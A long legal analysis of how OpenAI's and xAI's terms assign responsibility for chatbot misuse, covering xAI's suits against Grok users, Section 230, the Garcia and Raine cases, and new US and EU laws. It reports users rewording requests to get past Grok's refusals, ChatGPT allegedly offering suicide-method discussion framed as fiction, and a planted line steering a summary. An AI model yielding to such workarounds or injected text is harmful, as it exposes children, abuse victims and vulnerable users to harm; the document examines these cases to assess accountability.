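OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside Europe. xAI, now part of SpaceX, issues its terms in the name of SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. On October 27, 2026, it updated SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) and the enterprise *Terms of Service* (2026) that app developers accept.

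| | OpenAI, individuals | xAI, consumers | xAI, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | The user is "responsible for Content", meaning both | The user is responsible for both, and for actions Grok takes on their behalf | The business is "solely responsible" for input and for evaluating output |
| Rights in uploaded material | The user promises to have all the rights and permissions needed | The same, plus consent for any face or voice in the material | The business makes a similar promise "to the best of its knowledge" |
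| Other people's conduct | The user answers for all activity on the account | The same, and parents answer for their children's use | The business is "fully responsible and liable" for its end users |
| Claims by outsiders | Only businesses and organizations indemnify OpenAI | Every user indemnifies xAI, except consumers in Europe | xAI accepts no liability for output unless the contract expressly provides for it |

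OpenAI has separate business terms for app developers. Its *CSAM guidance* describes these developers as "responsible for ensuring that your users use OpenAI services" lawfully.

OpenAI and xAI differ most over claims by outsiders. Suppose a user pastes in a stranger's poem, asks for a parody and publishes the parody, and the poet sues the chatbot company. OpenAI's indemnity does not require an individual user to pay the company's legal bill. xAI's does, as far as the law allows, even if the user broke no rule, because it covers any claim "arising from or related to your use of the Service and Output".

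xAI is also stricter with consumers than with businesses. A business promises only that, as far as it knows, it has the rights to what it uploads. Someone who uploads a holiday snapshot promises outright to have every necessary consent, and also grants xAI the right to use the faces in it, even in public. A man who uploads a photo of his former girlfriend therefore claims to license her face to xAI. He has no such right to give. If she objects, xAI can point to his broken promise, but he made that promise to xAI and not to her.

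OpenAI and xAI both limit what a user can recover from them, though xAI makes an exception for willful misconduct and gross negligence. OpenAI's limit is $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

### From the model provider to the user

xAI's business terms show how responsibility passes down the chain. The app developer accepts xAI's usage policy and must have "legally enforceable" terms with its own users that protect xAI at least as well. xAI has no contract with those users, but the app developer is liable to xAI for everything they do.

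Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework app on xAI's model, and a 15-year-old uses it to write sexual taunts about a classmate. xAI can hold the tutoring company liable, and the tutoring company can make a claim against the student under its own terms. It will probably just close his account, since contracts with minors are hard to enforce and he has no money. The classmate he hurt is not a party to either contract.

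xAI lets its customers' users build integrations for further users, so the person typing may be three contracts away from the company that trained the model. Each business in between has to pass on the rules and find out whether anyone is breaking them.

If xAI reasonably believes that someone has broken its rules, it can block particular inputs or outputs without notice. xAI and the app developer must then share what they know and any relevant records with each other, and the app developer must suspend the offending user if xAI reasonably asks. xAI can also suspend the app developer. It normally allows at least two business days to fix the problem first, unless the activity is illegal.

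People who create bots take on similar duties. Under SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms*, anyone who shares a bot is "solely responsible" for its inputs and outputs. This fits poorly with how a bot works, because strangers write the inputs and xAI's model writes the outputs. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make the builder of a custom GPT responsible for the outside websites and services connected to it, which the builder at least chose.

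Anthropic's constitution puts the app developer, or operator, in much the same position. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators take on responsibility for ensuring that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms, which covers more than obeying the law. The constitution also guides Claude's behavior, so Claude has a reason to follow an odd instruction that could have a legitimate business purpose, because the operator has accepted this responsibility. But the operator cannot take over every duty. If a user's life is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services whatever the operator has told it.

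### What the model takes on trust

OpenAI also relies on its contracts when deciding what the model should refuse. In the Model Spec, OpenAI describes its usage policies as a complement to the model's rules and accepts that the model's behavior alone can't address every risk. It treats some harmful uses of ordinary answers as human misuse, to be handled through those policies.

A landlord might ask a chatbot for a polite letter announcing a rent increase and then send it only to tenants of one religion. The letter itself is unobjectionable. To prevent the discrimination, the chatbot would have to refuse everyone who wants a letter about rent, or question them about their tenants.

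The Model Spec also tells the model to assume that users have the rights to what they upload, because the terms forbid them to violate other people's rights. People therefore don't have to prove that they own a document before having it translated. But hardly anyone remembers agreeing to those terms, and nobody normally checks whether users follow them, so someone who uploads a stolen manuscript will get the same summary as its author.

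Trusting users makes sense when most of them would use the answer harmlessly, but not when the request is for a sexual image of a child, which is harmful no matter who asks for it or what they have promised.

### Tracing one user inside an app

An app developer can take responsibility for a user only if it can identify that user. All of an app's requests may reach the model provider through one business account, so 40 requests for sexual stories about children could come from one person or from 40. If the provider can't tell which, it may have to cut off the whole app.

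The stable identifiers that OpenAI asks for solve much of this problem. If all 40 requests carry the same identifier, the developer of an app with 5,000 users can close one account without affecting the other 4,999. If OpenAI warns the developer about that account and the abuse continues, it is also harder for the developer to claim that it didn't know.

An identifier represents an account rather than a person, so a banned user can return with a new email address. It also protects privacy less than it seems to. A hashed email address cannot simply be reversed, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match, unless the app developer adds a secret value before hashing.

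Tracing also depends on companies passing on what they know. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* describes a lawsuit by a Wyoming woman who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11. According to the suit, xAI sent NCMEC only the original photo and did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and the IP address. If that is true, xAI did not hand over information it had that could have identified the user it considers responsible.

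App developers can limit what a model provider sees later by choosing how long the provider keeps their data. xAI normally deletes business customers' content within 30 days but may keep some of it longer to investigate abuse. Under its zero-retention option, xAI deletes everything once it has delivered the reply or within an hour of generating the reply, whichever comes first. It keeps no logs, even for safety or legal compliance, and warns customers that it will have nothing to produce if a court demands the data.

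Zero retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses, suits a clinic that sends patients' notes to a model. It also prevents the provider from noticing that 40 requests over a month all came from one user. Only the app developer can then reconstruct what happened, and only if it has kept its own records. If neither company has records, nobody can identify the user who is responsible under the contract.

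### xAI's lawsuits against users

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood in federal court in Texas. Harwood is a 67-year-old man from South Carolina whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reports for Reuters that xAI accuses him of uploading non-sexual pictures of adults and children and using Grok to make sexual ones. The company wants damages and a court order permanently barring him from Grok.

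The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes xAI's complaint, which alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his requests to get around Grok's refusals. The complaint also calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

If the allegations are true, Harwood's persistence is strong evidence that he knew what he was doing. It is also evidence against xAI's safeguards, because rewording a refused request takes no technical skill. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* dates the uploads from December 8 to February 18, five weeks after xAI says it blocked all of Grok from making sexualized images of identifiable people on January 14. The dates alone don't show whether his later attempts succeeded. But a company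 has good reason to close a user's accounts long before ten weeks have passed if its model repeatedly refuses his requests to sexualize children.

The word "neutral" is also hard to defend. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) notes that in August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that could generate photorealistic nudity. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), two state attorneys general have made the mode part of their case against Musk's companies. The mode shows that xAI chose to offer sexual images, and so had to make sure that nobody could make them of real people or children. It doesn't prove that xAI wanted what Harwood allegedly made, because a nude picture of an invented adult is very different from an abused child's face on a sexual image.

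xAI also wants Harwood to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue the company. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, found no sign that any of them had. He has long argued that users, and not platforms, should be liable for what users do, but he objects to this suit because Musk had publicly enjoyed Grok's bikini pictures and xAI had made the abuse easy. Masnick also points out that xAI's argument rests on breach of contract, which would let it sue people who had broken its rules without breaking the law.

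Microsoft brought a somewhat similar case in 2024 against a group it accused of stealing access keys to make harmful images with a model on its Azure service. Tech Brew notes that there is no evidence Harwood hacked anything. According to xAI, he misled Grok, but he did so through ordinary accounts that anyone could open.

In August xAI sued a second user, an Arkansas photographer. gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) reports that the company accuses him of making sexual images of minors from pictures of his clients. Photographers often own the copyright in their portraits, so a promise that he had the rights to the images he uploaded might have been true, even though no parent who paid for a school portrait had consented to this use of it.

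Very few users will face lawsuits like these. In the Harwood complaint, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, and only two lawsuits are known so far. An indemnity is also worth no more than the user can pay. If a court ordered xAI to pay victims $5 million, a retired man with a house and a pension could cover only a small part of it.

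xAI has used its terms against someone who appeared in the images as well. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in New York over sexual images that she says Grok made of her. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) records that xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying". The contract gave xAI a claim against her because she had an account, even though her complaint was about what other people had asked Grok to do.

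### Who could have prevented the harm

A common principle in law and economics assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. This gives some support to contracts that make businesses and users responsible, because they often know more than the model provider about how a chatbot is being used, and responsibility gives them a reason to act on that knowledge. A landlord who asks for a letter about rent knows which tenants will receive it. A company that makes a diet app for teenagers knows that its users are 14, while the provider may see only a question about skipping lunch.

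But only the provider can change the model. xAI's contract had not stopped users from asking @Grok for sexual images, but the share of its images that were sexual fell sharply after xAI changed its system. A provider's fix can also protect every app that uses the model. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI on behalf of three people whose childhood photos users turned into abuse images, alleges that xAI also profited by licensing its image generator to other companies' apps. Those companies could each build their own checks, but none could retrain Grok.

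Contracts are also a weak way to influence users, who rarely read them. In the San José case, xAI argues that its terms require the plaintiffs to sue in Texas. According to KQED, the plaintiffs' lawyers respond that xAI has produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens their clients supposedly saw. One plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, more than 14 years before Grok existed.

If responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm, it therefore falls on different parties for different harms. For the landlord's letter, only the user could reasonably have prevented the discrimination. For the diet app, the developer should bear most of the responsibility, because it can tell the model that it is talking to teenagers. For sexual images of children, the provider should bear a large share, because it could refuse every such request without losing any legitimate use. That doesn't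 excuse Harwood if he did what xAI alleges. Two parties can both be responsible for the same image, and the victims don't have to choose between them just because xAI's contract assigns responsibility to one.

The provider also writes the terms. A small business can't negotiate a standard contract with OpenAI or xAI, and a user can only accept the terms or go elsewhere. Predictably, these contracts place most of the responsibility on businesses and users, so they are poor evidence of who should be responsible.

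### The forum export under these contracts

Suppose the small business built the forum volunteer's app on xAI's model. The business is responsible to xAI for what the volunteer does and has to pass xAI's conditions on to her. So when she uploads the 200 posts, she has probably already promised that she has the rights to them.

That promise may be false, because the parents wrote the posts and the forum's rules may let moderators read and delete them but not send them to an outside company. The business's own promise to xAI covers only what it knows, so the volunteer might be in breach when the business is not, even though most people wouldn't think she had done anything wrong.

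The contracts treat the volunteer no better if the summary is faulty, because both OpenAI and xAI make the people who receive output responsible for checking it before they use or share it. To discover that the planted line made the model leave out one author, she would have to compare the summary with all 200 posts, which is the work she wanted the app to do. The business could automate that comparison, and the provider could train the model to resist planted instructions, so both have more power than she does to prevent the mistake.

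Her identifier could also cause trouble if she uploads abusive posts every week, because the provider may see one user sending a steady stream of threats and ask the business to suspend her. The business should record that her account belongs to a moderator so that it can explain this before acting. If it chooses zero retention to protect the parents' posts, it should keep a short log of its own in case someone does misuse the app.

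The business could also ask the forum for permission to process its posts instead of relying on one volunteer's promise. The forum could tell parents when they join that its moderators use the app, and give them a way to object. Their children, whose illnesses and tantrums many of the posts describe, still would not have agreed to this.

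## Who is liable under American law

The parents whose posts the forum volunteer uploaded have no contract with the app developer or the model provider. If a faulty summary damages a parent's reputation, she has to sue for defamation, negligence or a defective product. The company she sues may argue that her claim is blocked by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that doesn't mention AI.

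### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. So if a user posts a lie about a neighbor on a forum, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not the forum. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a typical case. A user accused some people of working for scam artists, and the website refused to take the accusation down even though the user had agreed to its removal. A California court ruled that the website wasn't liable.

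A service can lose Section 230's protection by helping to develop the unlawful content. In August 2025 a federal appeals court refused to protect EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for car software. The government had alleged that EZ Lynk recruited and worked with the makers of software that defeats emission controls. Section 230 also doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it is no defense to a federal charge of distributing CSAM.

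Suppose one of the 200 forum posts falsely says that a named nursery worker hits children. If the app only stores the post and shows it to the volunteer, Section 230 should protect the app developer as it would protect a forum. The parent who wrote the post can still be liable.

A summary is a harder case. The law's definitions help the app developer because they include services whose software can "digest" or "translate" content. If the summary says that one member accuses the worker of hitting children, the developer can argue that the app has only digested somebody else's claim. But the definitions describe who may use the protection, not whether every word of a digest still comes from the original author. The blog's roundup includes two cases that suggest limits. A Texas court would not yet protect a man who had republished a news article, allegedly under his own headline and after learning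 that the article was inaccurate. A federal judge in Missouri treated the words a state senator had added to a repost as his or her own. If the summary adds that the worker has a criminal record, the developer can hardly attribute that to the parent.

Section 230's protection is weakest when the model writes something new. If the volunteer asks for a letter warning other parents, and the model invents a police investigation, no user supplied that claim. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, as saying it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. His view carries some weight, but courts interpret the text Congress passed and don't have to follow him.

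The volunteer might have better protection than the app developer. Section 230 covers users of a service as well as its providers, so if she reposts the invented claim, she could argue that it came from the company behind the model.

Chatbot companies have mostly avoided testing any of this in court. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not relied on Section 230 when a bereaved mother sued it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that companies avoid the question because asking a court to classify a model's output risks a ruling that the output isn't speech at all. The company could then lose First Amendment protection too.

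### Bouck v. Meta

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, concerns advertisements. Investors sued Meta after losing money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which scammers talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The scammers found their victims through ads on Facebook and Instagram. One ad appeared to show a Bank of America strategist, Savita Subramanian, promoting free trading lessons with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30% to 40%.

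43(B)log's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that the investors' case depended on three of Meta's tools. One chooses an ad's format and placement, and another recombines an advertiser's pictures, text and audio. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write text and make images. The investors alleged that scammers had used these tools at least to produce variations of the Subramanian ads.

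On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. He asked whether Meta had contributed materially to what made the ads illegal, which is the test in the federal courts of California and other western states. A service may arrange what users give it, but it loses protection if it creates the information itself. Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% a week. The tool repeated that offer but also added language that Seeborg wrote "was all Meta", including the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system".

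His reasoning suggests comparing a chatbot's reply with what the user supplied to find out where the harmful part came from. On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. The scammers had made up the false endorsements themselves, so Section 230 protected Meta.

Another part of the *Bouck* ruling could affect any company that uses moderation classifiers. Meta said it could not have known about the fraud because software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. He decided that a jury could infer that Meta knew, because the ads were so absurd. 43(B)log objects that he penalized Meta for reviewing ads automatically instead of not reviewing them at all. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Technology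 & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) criticizes him for dealing only superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something. If every classifier score counted as knowledge, a company could reduce its legal risk by checking less.

Seeborg's March ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. He did not find that Meta had written any of the fraudulent ads, and other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

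In June, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case because a federal law bars many state-law suits over false statements that led people to buy securities. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument also brought their case under the federal bar. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. Losing the protection of Section 230 therefore doesn't make a company liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim.

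Higher courts may take years to settle the question. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that in August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that companies can't appeal as soon as a judge denies them Section 230 protection, but must continue with the lawsuit first. If a company then settles, or wins for another reason as Meta did, the appeals court may never consider whether Section 230 applied.

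### The argument that a model is only a tool

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, set out the case for protecting Meta. A generative model's output depends on what the user asks for, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Courts already protect software that suggests keywords or chooses an audience on this basis. The lawyers also warn that calling Meta the "creator" of an ad has greater consequences than calling it a contributor, because someone who helps with another person's false advertising is normally liable only if they knew about it, while the advertiser can be liable without any intent to deceive.

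This argument is convincing when a user dictates a defamatory sentence and asks the model to correct the spelling, but much less so when a user asks an innocent question about a neighbor and the model invents a criminal conviction. The altered photos on X fall between these examples, because the person who told Grok to "put her in a bikini" chose the victim and how to humiliate her, but Grok made the picture.

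The phrase "in whole or in part" is a problem for the tool argument because it allows more than one party to be responsible for the same content. The model provider could be partly responsible even if the user was the main source. Reason quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts could treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent.

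Reason also quotes Jess Miers, a legal scholar, who finds it hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. That is a good reason to excuse companies whose safeguards were reasonable, but to decide which ones were, a court would have to examine what each company built and could have built, as it does in a negligence case, and Section 230 is meant to end cases before that stage.

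### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Many plaintiffs now base their claims on a chatbot's design rather than on who wrote its output. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. A negligence claim requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. Either claim can concern the company's own decisions, such as whether to check users' ages or end a dangerous conversation, and so may fall outside Section 230.

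Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the case proceed, dismissing only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

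The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words. Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reports. She did not rule that a chatbot's output can never be speech, so a company with a better argument could still persuade another judge.

Lawyers disagree about whether the judge in Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI decided that a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that she treated it as one, while Mondaq says that the question remained open. They probably disagree because she treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained about defects in the app, but not where Garcia complained about the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A character that encourages a child's obsession is harder to classify,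 because its design is difficult to separate from its words.

The ruling also affects companies that supply technology for other companies' chatbots. Conway kept Google in the case partly because it had given Character Technologies access to its cloud systems. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. The order doesn't make every model provider liable for every app, but a provider that works closely with an app developer can't assume the developer will be the only defendant.

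Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled before any court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They point out that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but did not use it to stop conversations about self-harm.

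The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's moderation scores. It alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photo of a noose, which the moderation system allegedly scored at 0% for self-harm.

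On a service of ChatGPT's size, a single flag is weak evidence of danger, but hundreds of flags on one account are stronger evidence. Even if only 8.7% of the 377 flags were correct, as in the earlier illustration, about 33 messages would have been real signs of danger. The photo's 0% score suggests that the system judged it without the rest of the conversation.

A jury might conclude that OpenAI had enough information to act. But no court in the case has decided whether automatic flags that nobody read count as knowledge, or what a company must do once it has them.

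OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, denying responsibility and blaming Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It cited terms of use that required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited discussing self-harm or trying to get around safeguards. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family alleges that ChatGPT itself told him it could discuss methods of suicide if he was writing a story.

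OpenAI's terms are relevant but probably not enough to end the case. Under product liability law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI almost certainly foresaw suicidal conversations, since it wrote a rule against them. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they show that a safeguard worked repeatedly, but they also raise the question of why the conversations continued after the first 20 or 50.

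In late January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the courts to handle *Raine* together with similar cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review counts 12. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and no court has ruled on the merits of these cases.

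Federal courts may reach different answers. One of the coordinated state cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. His estate is suing separately in federal court over his own death. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, refused in April to pause the federal suit while the state case continues.

### Warnings and promises

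OpenAI has won one case about false statements by ChatGPT. In 2023, a journalist named Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. It accurately summarized passages he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it wrote that the complaint accused a radio host named Mark Walters of embezzlement. The complaint had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

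In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, no reasonable person could have understood ChatGPT's output as stating actual facts, because of its warnings. The court also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, because it had worked extensively to reduce errors. Walters had conceded that he suffered no financial harm, and Riehl had quickly worked out that the accusation was false.

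These facts make *Walters* a weak guide to other cases. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may protect OpenAI when an experienced journalist checks an answer and publishes nothing. It should count for less if an employer rejects an applicant because of a conviction ChatGPT invented. It is irrelevant to the complaint of a woman in an altered photo, which doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

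A company's advertising can also weaken its warnings. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states also object to OpenAI presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Because OpenAI wrote these promises itself, a claim that they were false doesn't depend on who wrote a chatbot's reply. The states still have to prove that the promises were misleading.

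### When a user harms someone else

Victims of a user's violence have a harder case because another person chose to hurt them. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known what the Tumbler Ridge attacker planned, because its staff had reviewed and closed that attacker's account.

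Social media companies recently won a comparable case. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) reports on the November ruling about the 2022 racist attack in Buffalo. A chatbot company may not get the same result, because the material on a social network comes mainly from other users, while ChatGPT writes its own replies.

A court can sometimes protect a third party before it decides who is liable. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fueled his delusions about her. Within days of her filing suit, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

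### The suits against xAI

The lawsuits over Grok's sexualized images could test both Section 230 and product liability. Ashley St. Clair argues that Grok is a defective product, which would make xAI strictly liable. She told Fortune (2026) that some of the images appeared to show her as a minor. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned their photos into CSAM. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies their case as a possible test of Section 230.

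So far, the main rulings have been about where the plaintiffs can sue and whether they must give their names. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a July decision in which a New York judge refused to delay moving a case, which appears to be St. Clair's, to Texas, where xAI wants to defend it. Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* that the plaintiffs in the San José class action won the right to remain anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation.

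xAI has asked to move the San José case to Texas as well. It says that the plaintiffs who use X clicked a "Got it" button on a notice about new terms and then kept using their accounts, according to KQED. Three judges in the same district had already enforced X's requirement to sue in Texas. But in August another judge there refused to transfer *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case, because neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had made the terms conspicuous enough, according to PPC Land. A user can therefore be bound by X's terms and not by Grok's, even when both services belong to the same group.

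These disputes matter because a plaintiff who must reveal her name may drop her case, and a distant court adds cost and delay. But none of these rulings decides whether xAI is liable for the images. The suits that Oregon and Virginia filed in November are also at an early stage.

### Laws that assign duties directly

Legislators have begun to give companies specific duties, which spares victims some of the arguments about authorship and defective products.

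| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal part (2025) | Anyone who publishes intimate images | Not knowingly publishing such images of identifiable people without consent, whether real or realistic fakes | Federal prosecutors |
| Take It Down Act, removal rule (since May 2026) | Platforms that mainly host content from users | Removing an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and making reasonable efforts to remove identical copies | Federal Trade Commission |
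| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (since January 2026) | Companies that offer companion chatbots in the state | A protocol for suicidal users, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and extra protection for known minors | Injured users |
| New York's AI companion law (since November 2025) | Companies that operate AI companions in the state | A protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human | State attorney general |

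The federal removal rule clearly covers X, which is a forum for its users' posts. If @Grok publishes a nude image of a woman in a public thread, she can require X to remove it. The rule probably doesn't cover an ordinary ChatGPT or Grok conversation, because a private chat is not a forum. Shared links and image feeds are harder to classify. A feed is a forum for users' content, but a court might decide that the app containing it mainly does something else. The rule also covers services that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, which would include a website devoted to "undressing" people.

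The rule's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so it would normally exclude a picture that puts a clothed woman into a bikini, as many of the Grok images did. The rule also applies only if the victim or someone acting for her makes a request.

The criminal part applies to people who publish images, including through a chatbot. It is less clear whether a company "knowingly" publishes an image when its model posts one automatically. The user who asked @Grok for the image presumably knew Grok would post it, so prosecutors have an easier case against the user than against xAI.

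California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or productivity, so the forum volunteer's summarizing app should not be covered. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may be covered, because many people use it for companionship. The law places its duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the user, so an app developer can't leave them to the model provider.

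The law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide, and the protocol must include referrals to crisis services. Companies must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives users a clearer claim than arguing about whether a chatbot is a product, but it is easier to prove that a company has a protocol than that the protocol works in a long conversation.

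Another California law, AB 316, took effect at the same time. It bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was partly at fault, so the law does not rule out OpenAI's argument about misuse.

States have less freedom than Congress to order removals, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. California had required social networks to remove some election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. A federal judge sided with X, ruling that the requirement violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Section 230 doesn't block the Take It Down Act, because Congress can make exceptions to its own law, but someone could still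 challenge the Act under the First Amendment.

Minnesota's 2026 law instead bans companies from offering AI "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photos. Companies that break it face civil rather than criminal liability. xAI sued to block the law, and on September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it during the case. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". In *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, Ticong (2026) notes that Grok had changed in the state before the ruling.

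A law aimed at the tool can protect people who never find out about an image, because it doesn't depend on their complaints. It also raises a harder constitutional question than a removal rule, because it restricts what a company may let its users make. Frank has not answered that question. Gizmodo reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would consider them when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss.

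## Legal duties in Europe, Britain and other countries

American victims usually have to sue, and many of their cases depend on who wrote the harmful words. In the European Union and Britain, regulators can also fine a company for running a service badly, regardless of who wrote a particular message. But the regulators' powers depend on how the law classifies a chatbot, and legislators designed most of the categories for social networks and search engines.

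### When the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Three of its categories matter for chatbots, and a product can fall into more than one.

| Category | What the service does | Chatbot features that may fit | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Stores information that users supply, at their request | Uploaded files and saved chats | Accept notices of illegal content, give reasons for restrictions, report threats to life |
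| Online platform | Stores such information and also spreads it to the public | Public bots and image feeds | The same, plus appeals |
| Search engine | Lets users search, in principle, all websites | Web search inside a chatbot | Clear terms and transparency reports, plus risk assessments if it is very large |

A saved chat only partly fits the definition of hosting, because the user supplied the uploaded file but the model wrote the reply. The DSA protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal material if the service doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. To use that protection for a chatbot's replies, a company would have to argue that they really came from the user, much as American companies might under Section 230.

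Anyone can notify a hosting service that it is storing something illegal, but they must explain why the material is illegal and give its location. The company must then decide without undue delay, tell the person who complained what it decided, and disclose whether software made the decision. A woman who finds an altered photo of herself in a public feed can send its address, but she can't give a location for a photo that exists only in a stranger's private chat.

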